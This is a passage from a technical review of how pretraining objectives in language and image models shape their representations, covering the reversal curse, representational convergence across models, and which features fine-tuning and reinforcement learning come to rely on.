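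The language-modelling loss doesn't guarantee the hierarchical rule either. The 76% is an average over runs, some of which reached 100%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeats the question task with 80 random starts per setting and describes a distribution with two peaks, so the average can combine two quite different kinds of network. Architecture also has an effect. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025), Transformers with an added stack, a kind of memory suited to nested phrases, had a much stronger hierarchical bias than standard ones, especially on questions.

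### Next-token and masked models on equal terms

Masked diffusion models are now the main alternative to next-token models. They train by masking a varying share of the text, and they write by filling in a row of blanks over several steps.

Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, come closest to a matched comparison at a useful scale. They trained 50 models of 470 million parameters, all with the same architecture and a budget of 32 billion tokens. The models differed in how often the text repeated and in the weight α in the combined loss:

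loss = α × next-token loss + (1 − α) × masked loss

With no repetition, the best mixture used α = 63/64. It picked the grammatical sentence in about 82% of the pairs in BLiMP, a standard grammar test, compared with about 81% for a pure next-token model. Even this small gap may overstate the mixture's advantage, since the researchers chose the best of several values of α by average test score. The gap was larger when the models trained on the same 250 million tokens 128 times. The pure next-token model overfitted and scored about 67%, while the best mixture reached 78%. Models learned slowly from purely masked training. With little repetition, they did substantially worse than models that gave masked training between 1/256 and 1/16 of the weight, even on tests that let the model use words on both sides.

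In these experiments, the attention pattern changed along with the loss, because only the masked predictions could use later words. Samuel and Charpentier cite work by Xue and colleagues that removed this difference by restricting the masked models to earlier words too. That work also found masked diffusion alone to be a suboptimal objective for language. One result does point to a difference in what the models can do. Models trained on both losses could process a prompt in both directions and then score an answer from left to right, a combination absent from their training. In most settings, this improved their scores by more than a percentage point.

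*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares a next-token model and a masked model trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but the masked model had 31.6% more parameters and each model was trained only once. The next-token model began 99.8% of its stories with the word "Once", whereas 93.4% of the masked model's stories began with a five-word sequence that no other story shared. The training objective may not fully explain this difference, because the models also used different sampling settings, including a repetition penalty for the masked model alone.

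*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) addresses extractability more directly, because it measures how well a model's representations work for other tasks, such as classifying or retrieving text. With equal amounts of data, next-token training did well on some of these tasks. Next-token training followed by masked training was a data-efficient way to get strong representations, which suggests that models learn partly different things from the two losses.

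### Inside larger models

These matched comparisons measure scores and outputs. Researchers who have studied the internals of larger models have had to use public ones, whose training differs in many ways.

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared three language models in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*. Qwen2.5 is a next-token model, LLaDA is a masked diffusion model trained from scratch, and Dream started as Qwen2.5 and was then trained further with a diffusion loss. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each token's internal states in neighbouring layers, which is 1 when a layer leaves the state's direction unchanged.

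In LLaDA the similarity stayed above 0.95 through the first 13 layers, so these layers changed the direction of the states very little. LLaDA's states also varied smoothly from token to token until the later layers, while Qwen2.5's states changed substantially with each new token at every depth. LLaDA kept 94% of its score on a set of school mathematics problems when the researchers skipped six of its 32 layers, and Qwen2.5 kept 42% when they skipped four of its 28.

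Goel and colleagues attribute the contrast to the objective, but LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in training text, size and number of layers, any of which could contribute. Dream, which has Qwen2.5's architecture and started from its weights, was also trained with a diffusion loss, yet its pattern closely followed Qwen2.5's. This fits the researchers' view that early training leaves a lasting imprint. It fits equally well with the view that LLaDA's pattern comes from its own architecture or corpus.

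In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) asked what survives such retraining. They compared Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA-2 with its diffusion version, DiffuLLaMA. For each task, they estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the right answer and kept the 1,000 that contributed most.

One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer follows from the earlier words. Qwen2.5 and Dream shared about 320 of their top 1,000 connections on this task. Disabling the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling the same number of others left it at about 92%. Another task, Countdown, required combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 97 from 25, 4 and 3, so early choices had to suit the final result. Here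 the two models shared only about 16 connections. The average depth of the important connections moved from layer 16.5 in Qwen2.5 to layer 4.8 in Dream, and from 17.1 to 5.3 in the LLaMA pair.

The change in depth is better evidence than the overlap. When filling a gap in a text, which also depends on later words, Qwen2.5 and Dream shared more connections than on the name task, but the important ones had still moved to much earlier layers. The results cover only problems that both models solved, about a fifth of the Countdown set. The two models in each pair started from the same weights, which rules out several other explanations. But the loss, the training data, the generation method and the course of training all changed together, so Kong and colleagues don't attribute the reorganisation to the loss alone.

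The two studies are compatible, because Dream's layers can resemble those of Qwen2.5 on average even if the connections that solve Countdown are in different places. Later training on values may similarly leave most of a model's structure alone and reorganise the parts that the new task needs. This extrapolates from puzzles, though, and retraining with a diffusion loss is a much larger intervention than most value fine-tuning.

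### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

The reversal curse is the clearest case of a training objective leaving something unlearned. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may complete that sentence correctly but fail to answer "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" Strong models can often make the inference when the fact is in the prompt, so the failure occurs when they have to retrieve it from their weights.

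Because the name comes before the film in the text, the next-token loss trains the model to predict the film from the name but not the reverse. A masked loss sometimes hides the name, and the model then has to recover it from the film.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained small models from scratch on 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations. Most facts appeared in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. They held back the reverse of 200 facts for testing, on which the next-token model scored near 0% and the masked model 100%. Both models were trained on the same data, but the masked model could also use later words. When the researchers kept the masked loss but never hid the first entity, accuracy fell to zero, which is good evidence that the prediction targets matter, and not just the ability to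 see in both directions.

Their tests on pretrained models are much less controlled, because the models differ in size and training history as well as objective. On facts about fictional celebrities, the masked model BERT (340 million parameters) scored 86.4%, while the next-token model Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) scored near zero.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the next-token loss. It places a copy of the sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence, so the model has to predict the missing name from the words around the gap. This raised accuracy to 99.5% in the small models and to 45% on the celebrity facts. The method could be called a new objective or a new data format, and the choice is partly a matter of labelling.

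Models trained with either kind of masking seem to have stored a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, even when they answered reversed questions correctly. Their internal states for the two remained far apart, and a linear probe had trouble telling apart the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from that fact to some other fact. However, a linear probe could miss a more complicated link between the entries.

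The masked objective also isn't the whole explanation, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out. Filling the gap in "[blank] is B" is a different task from filling it in "B is [blank]", so learning one need not teach the other. In a one-layer network, they write the support that B gives to the answer A as a product:

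support for A = attention from the blank to B × stored link from B to A

If the network uses word order only to compute attention, the stored link is the same for both sentences. Training on one sentence then strengthens a link that the network can also use for the other, provided that the blank still attends to B.

One test used pairs of symbols that always appeared in one order. A masked network got between 34% and 56% of reversed cases right, depending on sequence length, and a next-token network got none. A second test changed only how the masked network encodes position. For sequences of ten symbols, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when each position had its own learned code, 43.1% with the rotary method common in current models, and 99.8% with a method that adjusts attention by distance. The loss and the text stayed the same, so the difference came from the architecture.

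Changing the data can also weaken the curse under ordinary next-token training. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the fine-tuning data of a model with 1 billion parameters. The model's success rate on reversed questions rose from near zero to 50%. They prove that a one-layer next-token network trained only on forward facts gives every candidate for the reversed answer the same score, and that adding the extra sentences makes the correct candidate score highest. "The name of Alice is Alice" contains no information about whom Alice married, but another of their examples, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", comes closer to stating the reversed fact.

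The reversal curse therefore persists in ordinary next-token training, but the next-token loss doesn't make it unavoidable. Of the three ways pretraining might limit value learning, it most resembles a missing feature, except that the model may represent both entities well and lack only the link from one to the other. The repair also depends on what the model has already learned. Ma and colleagues' proof assumes that the network represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", a structure they expect pretraining to supply.

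## Do image models depend on the objective too, and does scale remove the difference?

The effect of the objective is clearer in image models than in language models because researchers have trained the same kind of network on the same photographs with very different losses. Depending on the loss, a network may keep or discard information about an object's colour or the direction it faces. A well-known hypothesis is that these differences fade as models become more capable. There is good evidence that capable models converge on which inputs they represent as similar, but this convergence is probably too coarse to determine which of two related concepts fine-tuning would pick up.

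### What each loss rewards

A reconstruction loss damages a picture and trains the network to restore it. In the best-known version, the masked autoencoder (MAE), training blanks out a large share of the picture. An encoder turns the rest into an internal representation, and a decoder turns that representation back into pixels:

loss = average squared difference between the original pixels and decoder(encoder(damaged picture))

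A sky that fills half the picture contributes thousands of pixels to this average, and a bird's beak perhaps a few dozen. The network therefore reduces its error most by representing whatever explains the most variation in the pixels. Ignoring a small detail adds little error, even if that detail determines the species.

Joint-embedding losses have no decoder. Training makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping, flipping or recolouring it, and rewards the network for giving both copies similar representations. The network could achieve this by giving every picture the same representation, so something has to keep different pictures apart. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo do it by making the network pick out the matching copy from among other pictures:

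loss = −log [e^s(match) / (e^s(match) + the sum of e^s(other) over the other pictures)]

Here s measures how similar two representations are. BYOL and DINO are joint-embedding methods that rely on the design of the network instead. Either way, the network can discard whatever differs between the two copies. Once it can tell pictures apart, training does little to make it represent anything more.

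Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the representation of one part of the input from another part, such as the next frame of a video from the current one. Because the target is a representation rather than pixels, the network can discard unpredictable detail, such as the exact flicker of leaves in the wind, but it is also biased towards whatever is easy to predict.

Whether a network represents colour can depend on whether the developer recolours the training pictures. Suppose training tints one copy of a bicycle photograph blue and the other green, and the network has to match them against three other pictures. Let the similarity score s be 2 for identical representations and 0 for unrelated ones. If the network represents only the bicycle's shape, the match scores 2 and the loss is 0.34. If half of the representation (measured by squared length) encodes colour, and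 the two tints are unrelated, the score falls to 1 and the loss rises to 0.74. Training will therefore remove colour from the representation. If the developer never recolours pictures, two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so colour helps the network find the match.

A later task that needs colour, such as sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, is then harder to learn. If the encoder stays frozen, the classifier may have no colour feature to use. If fine-tuning also changes the encoder, the network can learn to use colour from the pixels, but only from the labelled examples. Next-token prediction has no close counterpart to recolouring, because it doesn't explicitly train the model to treat two different sentences as the same. Evidence from image models may therefore overstate how much information a language objective removes by design.

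### Colour against shape in a linear network

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solve linear versions of both approaches exactly. Their theorems cover any linear encoder, but they become very simple if the properties of a picture vary independently. Let v be how much a property varies across the pictures, and a how much extra variation the alterations add to it. Each property then gets a score:

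reconstruction score = v² / (v + a)

joint-embedding score = v / (v + a)

A network with room for k properties keeps the k with the highest scores. The joint-embedding score depends only on the ratio of a to v, so a property gains nothing from being prominent. The reconstruction score is the same ratio multiplied by v, so prominent properties have an advantage.

Suppose colour has a variance of 3 and shape a variance of 1, cropping adds 0.25 to shape, and the network has room for one property. These numbers are not from the paper. Shape then scores 0.8 under both losses, and the outcome depends on how strongly training recolours the pictures:

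| Variance added by recolouring | Colour's reconstruction score | Reconstruction keeps | Colour's joint-embedding score | Joint embedding keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | Colour | 1.0 | Colour |
| 3 | 1.5 | Colour | 0.5 | Shape |
| 12 | 0.6 | Shape | 0.2 | Shape |

Joint embedding drops colour once recolouring adds more than 0.75, while reconstruction drops it only once recolouring adds more than 8.25. In the middle row, both methods use the same pictures, alterations and network size, so the difference in which property they keep comes from the loss alone.

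Van Assel and colleagues treat the dropped property as noise, and conclude that joint embedding is better when irrelevant properties vary a lot and reconstruction is better when they vary little. With a single relevant property, the two are equally good when the noise varies exactly as much as that property. But the developer decides which properties count as irrelevant. If the later task is about colour, joint embedding is the worse choice in the middle row, for the same reason it was better for shape.

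More unlabelled pictures don't help, because neither score depends on how many there are. In the linear model, supervised learning recovers from badly chosen alterations if it has enough labelled examples, since the same label then appears with many different values of the irrelevant property. But the two pretraining losses need suitable alterations even with unlimited data, which limits what anyone can teach a model with a frozen encoder.

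Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on photographs with increasingly severe damage. They froze the features and trained a linear probe to classify the object. Going from mild to severe pixelation lowered MAE's accuracy from 64.9% to 46.8%, but DINO's only from 68.7% to 60.2%. Averaged over pixelation, random noise and blur, MAE lost 25% of its accuracy and DINO lost 10.5%. Both are vision transformers, so these results broadly support the theory, although their training recipes differ in more than the loss.

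### Features that joint embedding misses

Joint embedding can also lose properties that no alteration targets. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) studies pictures with one large region and several small ones, each with its own pattern. It proves that a one-layer transformer trained with masked reconstruction learns to attend to each region separately. With a contrastive loss, the same kind of network attends mainly to the large region, even when that region is only moderately dominant. A plausible reason is that the large region's pattern is enough to tell pictures apart, whereas a missing patch in a small region can only be restored from the rest of that region.

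*Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (Farndale, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) reports a practical case of simplicity bias in microscope images of tissue, in which each channel shows a different protein. Networks trained with two standard joint-embedding losses classified broad cell types with 88% to 90% accuracy, but reached only 55% to 57% on a subtler task about T cells, a type of immune cell. The researchers then tied separate parts of the representation to separate channels, so that the network could not satisfy the loss with the easy channels alone. Accuracy on T cells rose to between 81% and 85%, which shows that the images had contained the information, and accuracy on the broad types hardly changed. The bias arises during pretraining, before anyone has specified a task, and leaves later training with an uneven set of features.

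### Signals that are slow but irrelevant

Predictive losses fail in a different way. Videos often contain things that stay constant within a recording but differ between recordings, such as the lighting or dust on the lens. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, added such patterns to two sets of videos, one of a randomly moving dot and one of a real pendulum. They trained two quite different predictive networks, one on each set.

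Each network had to predict the representation of a coming moment and pick out the correct one from among those of moments in other recordings. A network can do this perfectly using only the dust pattern, which stays the same within a recording and differs between recordings. As the pattern got stronger, probes for the dot's position or the pendulum's angle fell to little better than guessing. Using more recordings or longer ones didn't help. When the pendulum network had a two-dimensional representation, its states normally formed a ring that followed the angle. Adding a fixed pattern broke the ring into separate clusters for separate recordings.

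Gulati and Nemenman fixed this by taking the wrong options from other times in the same recording. All the options then shared the dust pattern, so it no longer helped identify the right one, and the probe's error stayed close to that of a network trained directly on the right answers. The fix needs recordings in which the system moves through much of its range, and it works less well when the dust pattern drifts over a period about as long as a recording.

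This is one of the clearest demonstrations that the objective matters, because the videos, networks and loss formula all stayed the same. It also limits Van Assel and colleagues' finding that joint embedding copes well with strong noise. In their scoring, a pattern that is identical in both views has an a of zero and so gets the highest possible joint-embedding score, 1. Joint embedding removes noise only if something in training makes the noise differ between the things it matches.

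### What fine-tuning did to reconstruction features

An older comparison, *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023), followed such differences through fine-tuning. It covered three vision transformers of the same size, all pretrained on the ImageNet photographs: MAE, and the joint-embedding models DINO and MoCo-v3. It measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' tables of similarities between all pairs of inputs. The two joint-embedding models had very similar features, and MAE's differed from both. When the comparison included convolutional networks, an older architecture, models with the same type of objective were generally more alike than models with the same architecture.

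A linear probe on the final layer named the object correctly 77.8% of the time for DINO, 76.3% for MoCo-v3 and 67.7% for MAE. A probe on all of MAE's layers reached 70.1%, and a deeper, nonlinear probe on its final layer also did somewhat better than the linear one. So MAE represented some of the information that the linear probe missed, but in earlier layers or in a nonlinear form.

The researchers also trained a generator to produce pictures from the final representations. Given a joint-embedding representation of an animal facing left, it produced animals facing either way, but with MAE's representation the animals always faced left. Insensitivity to direction helps with naming animals but would be a handicap in a task that depends on where an animal is heading. None of the three methods, MAE, MoCo-v3 and DINO, had the best features for everything. MAE's frozen features were better than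 MoCo-v3's at locating objects, with a precision score of 30.3 against 28.8, and DINO was ahead of both until the researchers removed a part of its training that used crops of different sizes.

Supervised fine-tuning on object names removed much of the difference. After fine-tuning, MAE's features were highly similar to those of a MoCo-v3 model that had not been fine-tuned, and they no longer depended on the direction an object faced. Information about object class moved into the final layer, so a probe did no better by also using the earlier layers.

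This is encouraging because a large set of labels overcame a poor starting point, but the conditions favoured fine-tuning. ImageNet's many labels contain plenty of evidence that direction doesn't matter, because the same label covers animals facing both ways. Preference data that never separate accuracy from agreement contain no comparable evidence about which of the two matters. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can reorganise features when the labels require it, but doesn't test cases where they don't.

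### Do capable models converge anyway?

The strongest objection to all this is that the differences may be temporary. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, data or objective. On this view, images and text reflect the same world, so a good enough model of either has to capture the same structure. If that is right, the choice between next-token and masked prediction should matter less as models improve.

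Huh and colleagues' main evidence compares vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the picture-caption pairs. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023). Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, although the language models had not been trained on pictures.

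In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared newer vision and language models and got a score of 0.14 on the Wikipedia pairs, which means the two models' lists shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. The score was above 0.3 on two datasets with clearer captions. On the Wikipedia pairs, two vision models scored 0.54 with each other and two language models about 0.5, so even models of the same kind disagreed on roughly half of each input's ten nearest neighbours. Most of the agreement between pictures and text was confined to about 100 dimensions, while the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120.

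### Which trends survive correction

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that width and depth can make larger models seem more alike than they are. With a fixed number of inputs, the CKA score of two unrelated sets of random numbers rises with the number of dimensions, and larger models usually have more dimensions. Depth matters because researchers commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models allow more comparisons, which raises the maximum by chance.

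They correct for both by shuffling. Pairing pictures with the wrong captions destroys any real relationship, so repeating the whole analysis on shuffled pairs, including the search for the best layers, shows what chance alone can produce. They take a high percentile of these scores as a threshold and rescale:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

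This correction removed much of the trend in the global measures, which use the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them.

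Counting shared neighbours has problems too. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a million pairs, still counting ten neighbours, and the link between shared neighbours and the language model's ability became much weaker. The link also did not extend to newer language models on the Wikipedia pairs. Herbst and colleagues blame the captions for part of this. With detailed captions, newer models' scores on a general-knowledge test correlated with agreement at 0.66, and at 0.59 after the researchers shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with agreement. What models converge on may therefore have more to do with knowledge of the visible world than with general ability, and it is far from clear that this includes moral concepts.

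### Attempts to reconcile the results

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. The researchers compared models' minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs into one network with the shortest possible total length of links. The trees of better models had more linked pairs in common, even after correction for chance. As the researchers required the lengths of those links to match more closely, the similarity scores fell and improved less with model quality.

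Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, treat the rival conclusions as answers to questions of different difficulty. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on all neighbours, but the reverse doesn't follow, so a pair can pass the easier test and fail the harder one. This explains several of the conflicts:

- Ten neighbours out of 16,384 inputs are much closer together than ten out of 256, so a larger test with the same number of neighbours is stricter. Shared neighbours between vision and language models fell from a median of 0.091 to 0.0085 over this range. Chance falls even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the agreement went from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. The scores were much more stable when the number of neighbours grew with the test.
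- Links from an input to its nearest neighbour made up about 88% of the links that two models' spanning trees shared. The trees therefore add less evidence of global agreement than they seem to.
- Correcting the highest score over all layers can itself remove or reverse a trend. It turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and size into −0.85 for one family of language models, but hardly changed it for another (0.93 to 0.89). At fixed layers, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families.

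Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their results also suggest caution about the trend in shared neighbours, which most of the other researchers accept. In one family, normalising the features differently changed the trend from 0.84 to −0.92.

They also test directly, in an idealised setting, whether the objective matters. They prove that two different contrastive losses, given enough examples of the same relationships, agree on the order of all distances but never on the distances themselves. In simulations with only eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of networks agreed on the full order after about 270 million examples, but 94 did after 17 billion. If real models differed only in this way, an order-preserving rule could convert one model's distances into another's. For real vision and language models, the best such rule explained only about 0.1%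 more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit did, so these models also differ in other ways.

None of the comparisons between vision and language models isolates the objective, because the models also differ in data and in the kind of input they receive. Shekhar and colleagues kept the photographs constant, but at only one model size. To show that scale removes the effect of the objective, a study would have to train models with different losses on the same data at several sizes and find that the gap between them closes. Some evidence suggests that the objective still matters in recent models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examines whether two models that represent one set of pictures similarly also do so for another set. This held more reliably for self-supervised vision models than for models trained to classify pictures or match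 them with text.

### Same neighbours, opposite preferences

Even if convergence on neighbours is real and continues, different models would not necessarily learn the same values from the same feedback. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. Like Elhage and colleagues, they treat a representation as a sum of the directions of the attributes present, each multiplied by its strength, plus noise. An input's attributes don't depend on the model, so good models share them. Inputs with many attributes in common are neighbours in any model whose noise is small and whose directions are nearly perpendicular. But the strengths and directions depend on the model, including its objective, so two models can share neighbours and still give the same attribute very different strengths. In support of this account, they extracted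 sparse features from many models and found that these usually agreed better across models than the original representations did.

An invented example shows how this could affect a reward model. Take a hundred questions with four answers each: one accurate and agreeable, one only accurate, one only agreeable, and one neither. Two models, X and Y, represent each question along its own direction with strength 10. Model X also represents accuracy with strength 2 and agreement with strength 1, and model Y does the reverse. All these directions are perpendicular. In both models, each answer's three nearest neighbours are the other answers to the same question. The models therefore score 1, the maximum, for overlap between those neighbours, and their CKA is about 0.99.

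A developer then freezes both models and trains a reward layer on ambiguous comparisons, in which people prefer an answer that is both accurate and agreeable to one that is neither. If the layer's weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent increases them in proportion to the strengths of the features, so model X's weights on accuracy and agreement grow in the ratio 2 to 1. The reward for each property is its weight times its strength, so accuracy contributes four times as much reward as agreement. In model Y, agreement contributes four times as much as accuracy. The reward model built on X therefore scores an accurate answer that contradicts the user above an inaccurate one that agrees, while the one built on Y does the reverse.

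A finer measure that compared only the single nearest neighbour of each answer would distinguish X from Y, because X places answers of equal accuracy closest together, while Y does this for answers of equal agreeableness. But the published scores come from pictures and captions whose neighbours probably reflect mainly subject matter, much like those of the hundred questions here. We can therefore learn little from a high average score about two concepts that vary within a subject.

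Functional tests don't necessarily help either. Model stitching feeds one model's representations into another through a simple learned mapping and tests whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied models that predict how an environment will change, and reports that such a mapping preserved planning ability across several pairs of good models. This is stronger evidence of shared content than a similarity score. But a mapping that halves one strength and doubles the other would turn model X's representations into model Y's, so the two could pass a stitching test and still learn opposite preferences.

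*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that similarity measures based on covariance can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs whenever either of two things is present, correlation alone can't show which one it represents. For example, if agreement and accuracy always occurred together in the test inputs, two models could match perfectly on such a measure even if one represented only accuracy and the other only agreement.

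Convergence would make the pretraining objective irrelevant to value learning only if models with different objectives represented correlated concepts separately and made the same one easier to use. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning such models on the same data, chosen to fit either concept, and comparing their choices on examples where the concepts disagree.

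## When two concepts fit the fine-tuning data equally well, which one does the model use?

In experiments on small language models, fine-tuned models usually used the concept that was easier to extract from the pretrained model. Examples that distinguished the two concepts could change this, but models needed more of them when the intended concept was harder to extract. Long reinforcement learning also influences which concept the model uses, because a strategy that earns reward in many different tasks can become common even if the model seldom used it at first.

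### Measuring how easy a feature is to extract

After fine-tuning on a standard dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer." It relied on the two sentences sharing all their words, a cue that was right for 90% of such pairs in the training data. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal states more than 90% of the time. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a model would rely on the weaker cue when it represented a better one.

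A probe's final accuracy can't explain this, because it doesn't show how much training the probe needed. Lovering and colleagues therefore used minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits it takes to send someone a list of labels when both sides already have the inputs and the model. The sender transmits a first block of yes-or-no labels at one bit each. Both sides then train the same classifier on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this with longer and longer blocks:

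MDL = bits for the first block + Σ −log₂ p(labels in the next block | classifier trained on all earlier blocks)

Suppose there are 1,000 labels and the first 100 cost a bit each. If the classifier then gives every correct label a probability of 95%, the other 900 cost 0.07 bits each and the total is 167 bits. If it guesses at random until it has seen 600 labels and only then reaches 95%, the total is 630. Both classifiers end up equally accurate, but one feature was much easier to extract than the other. To compare two features, the researchers take a ratio:

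relative extractability = MDL(rival) / MDL(intended)

If the rival feature takes 167 bits and the intended feature takes 630, the ratio of rival to intended is 0.26. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier.

Lovering and colleagues let the whole model change while they trained these classifiers, so their MDL measures how quickly the model learns a feature in isolation during fine-tuning. This is broader than what a probe can read from fixed activations, which makes it less surprising that the measure predicts what happens when two features compete. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) takes a similar approach, on the grounds that ordinary probing can give paradoxical results.

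### Four kinds of example

The word "ever" normally needs a negative context, as in "No guest ever complained." A model learning to spot ungrammatical sentences could learn this rule, or it could just check for "no" or "not". These invented sentences, modelled on one of Lovering and colleagues' tests, show the possible combinations:

| Features present | Sentence | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | No guest ever complained. | Yes |
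| Neither | The guest ever complained. | No |
| Rival only | The guest who was not tired ever complained. | No |
| Intended only | Few guests ever complained. | Yes |

A training set is ambiguous if every sentence has both the intended feature and the rival feature, or neither. Sentences with only the rival feature distinguish the two. The researchers varied the share of these sentences in the training set to measure how much evidence a model needed before it stopped relying on the rival. They did not train on sentences with only the intended feature, which are often hard to generate.

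They built 20 pairs of features, each matching an intended feature based on one of three grammatical rules with a rival such as sentence length or tense, and fine-tuned five models on about 2,000 sentences at a time. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of sentences with only the rival feature that a model needed to become almost perfect. The easier the intended feature was relative to its rival, the smaller this share. The rank correlation between relative ease and this share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), −0.67 for T5 (which learned to restore missing stretches of text) and −0.50 for GPT-2 (an early next-token model from OpenAI). When the intended feature was clearly easier, models used it even if no training examples distinguished it from its rival. This is what the theory of diagonal networks would lead us to expect.

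Next-token training could explain the weaker correlation for GPT-2, but so could the models' differences in size and pretraining text, and 20 pairs are too few to conclude much from the gap.

BERT and T5 could learn every intended feature when no other feature competed with it, so their failures weren't due to missing features. Lovering and colleagues conclude that "one feature may hide the other", so fine-tuning may fail to bring out a feature that pretraining left too hard to extract.

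They also point out that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. Their experiment also doesn't show that pretraining made the easy features easy. A small recurrent network without pretraining behaved similarly on sequences of numbers. It learned to check for a 1 instead of a 2 when only 0.1% of the examples were rival-only, but failed to learn to compare the first and last numbers even with far more evidence. Hermann and colleagues cite a similar result for images, in which networks tended to favour whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to decode before training. Some features are probably easy for a network whatever its pretraining, so a convincing test of pretraining's effect has to vary the pretraining.

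### More text, and examples in a prompt

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tests this question by comparing RoBERTa models pretrained on different amounts of text. The researchers took models that had passed control experiments and fine-tuned them on ambiguous sentences, whose labels fitted both a grammatical feature and a surface one. They then calculated a linguistic bias score to show which feature each model had followed. Pretraining could teach a model to prefer the grammatical feature, but only with a large amount of text.

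This is better evidence than the correlations are that pretraining can change which of two concepts a model uses. However, the effect comes from the amount of data, not the objective. The same extra text might also help much less with a moral concept than with grammar, which a model practices constantly when it predicts text.

A prompt can be ambiguous in the same way as fine-tuning data, even though it doesn't change the model's weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples and then a new case. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. On reviews that separated the two, such as praise for a restaurant, GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment.

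When comparing two passages, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on surface features such as shared words, while an instruction-tuned version relied on meaning. The two versions also differed in their pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not fully explain the difference.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less natural feature. The instruction-tuned version followed it in 30.5% of test cases by default, averaged over several datasets. Distinguishing examples raised this to 51.6%, and a short explanation after each example raised it to 64.3%. Telling the model which feature mattered therefore worked better than adding examples from which it had to infer the feature. Strong preferences were hard to change by any method. The model still classified reviews by sentiment even when instructions or distinguishing examples favoured a feature such as the final punctuation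 mark.

### Reinforcement learning with GPT-2

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, adapted Lovering and colleagues' design to reinforcement learning. GPT-2 had to continue the opening of a film review. A feature of the prompt determined whether the continuation should be positive or negative, and a separate sentiment model scored the result:

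reward = positivity score, if the intended feature is present

reward = −(positivity score), if it is absent

In one task, the intended feature was a high rating out of ten at the start of the prompt, and the rival was the word "review" after the rating. The researchers measured the minimum description length (MDL) of both features in GPT-2 before reinforcement learning. They varied the share of the 24,576 training prompts that contained only the rival feature, and recorded how many of these GPT-2 needed to earn a high reward on new ones.

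| Intended feature | Rival feature | Relative extractability | Share of rival-only prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hyphen at the start | An even number of spaces | 5.64 | 0 |
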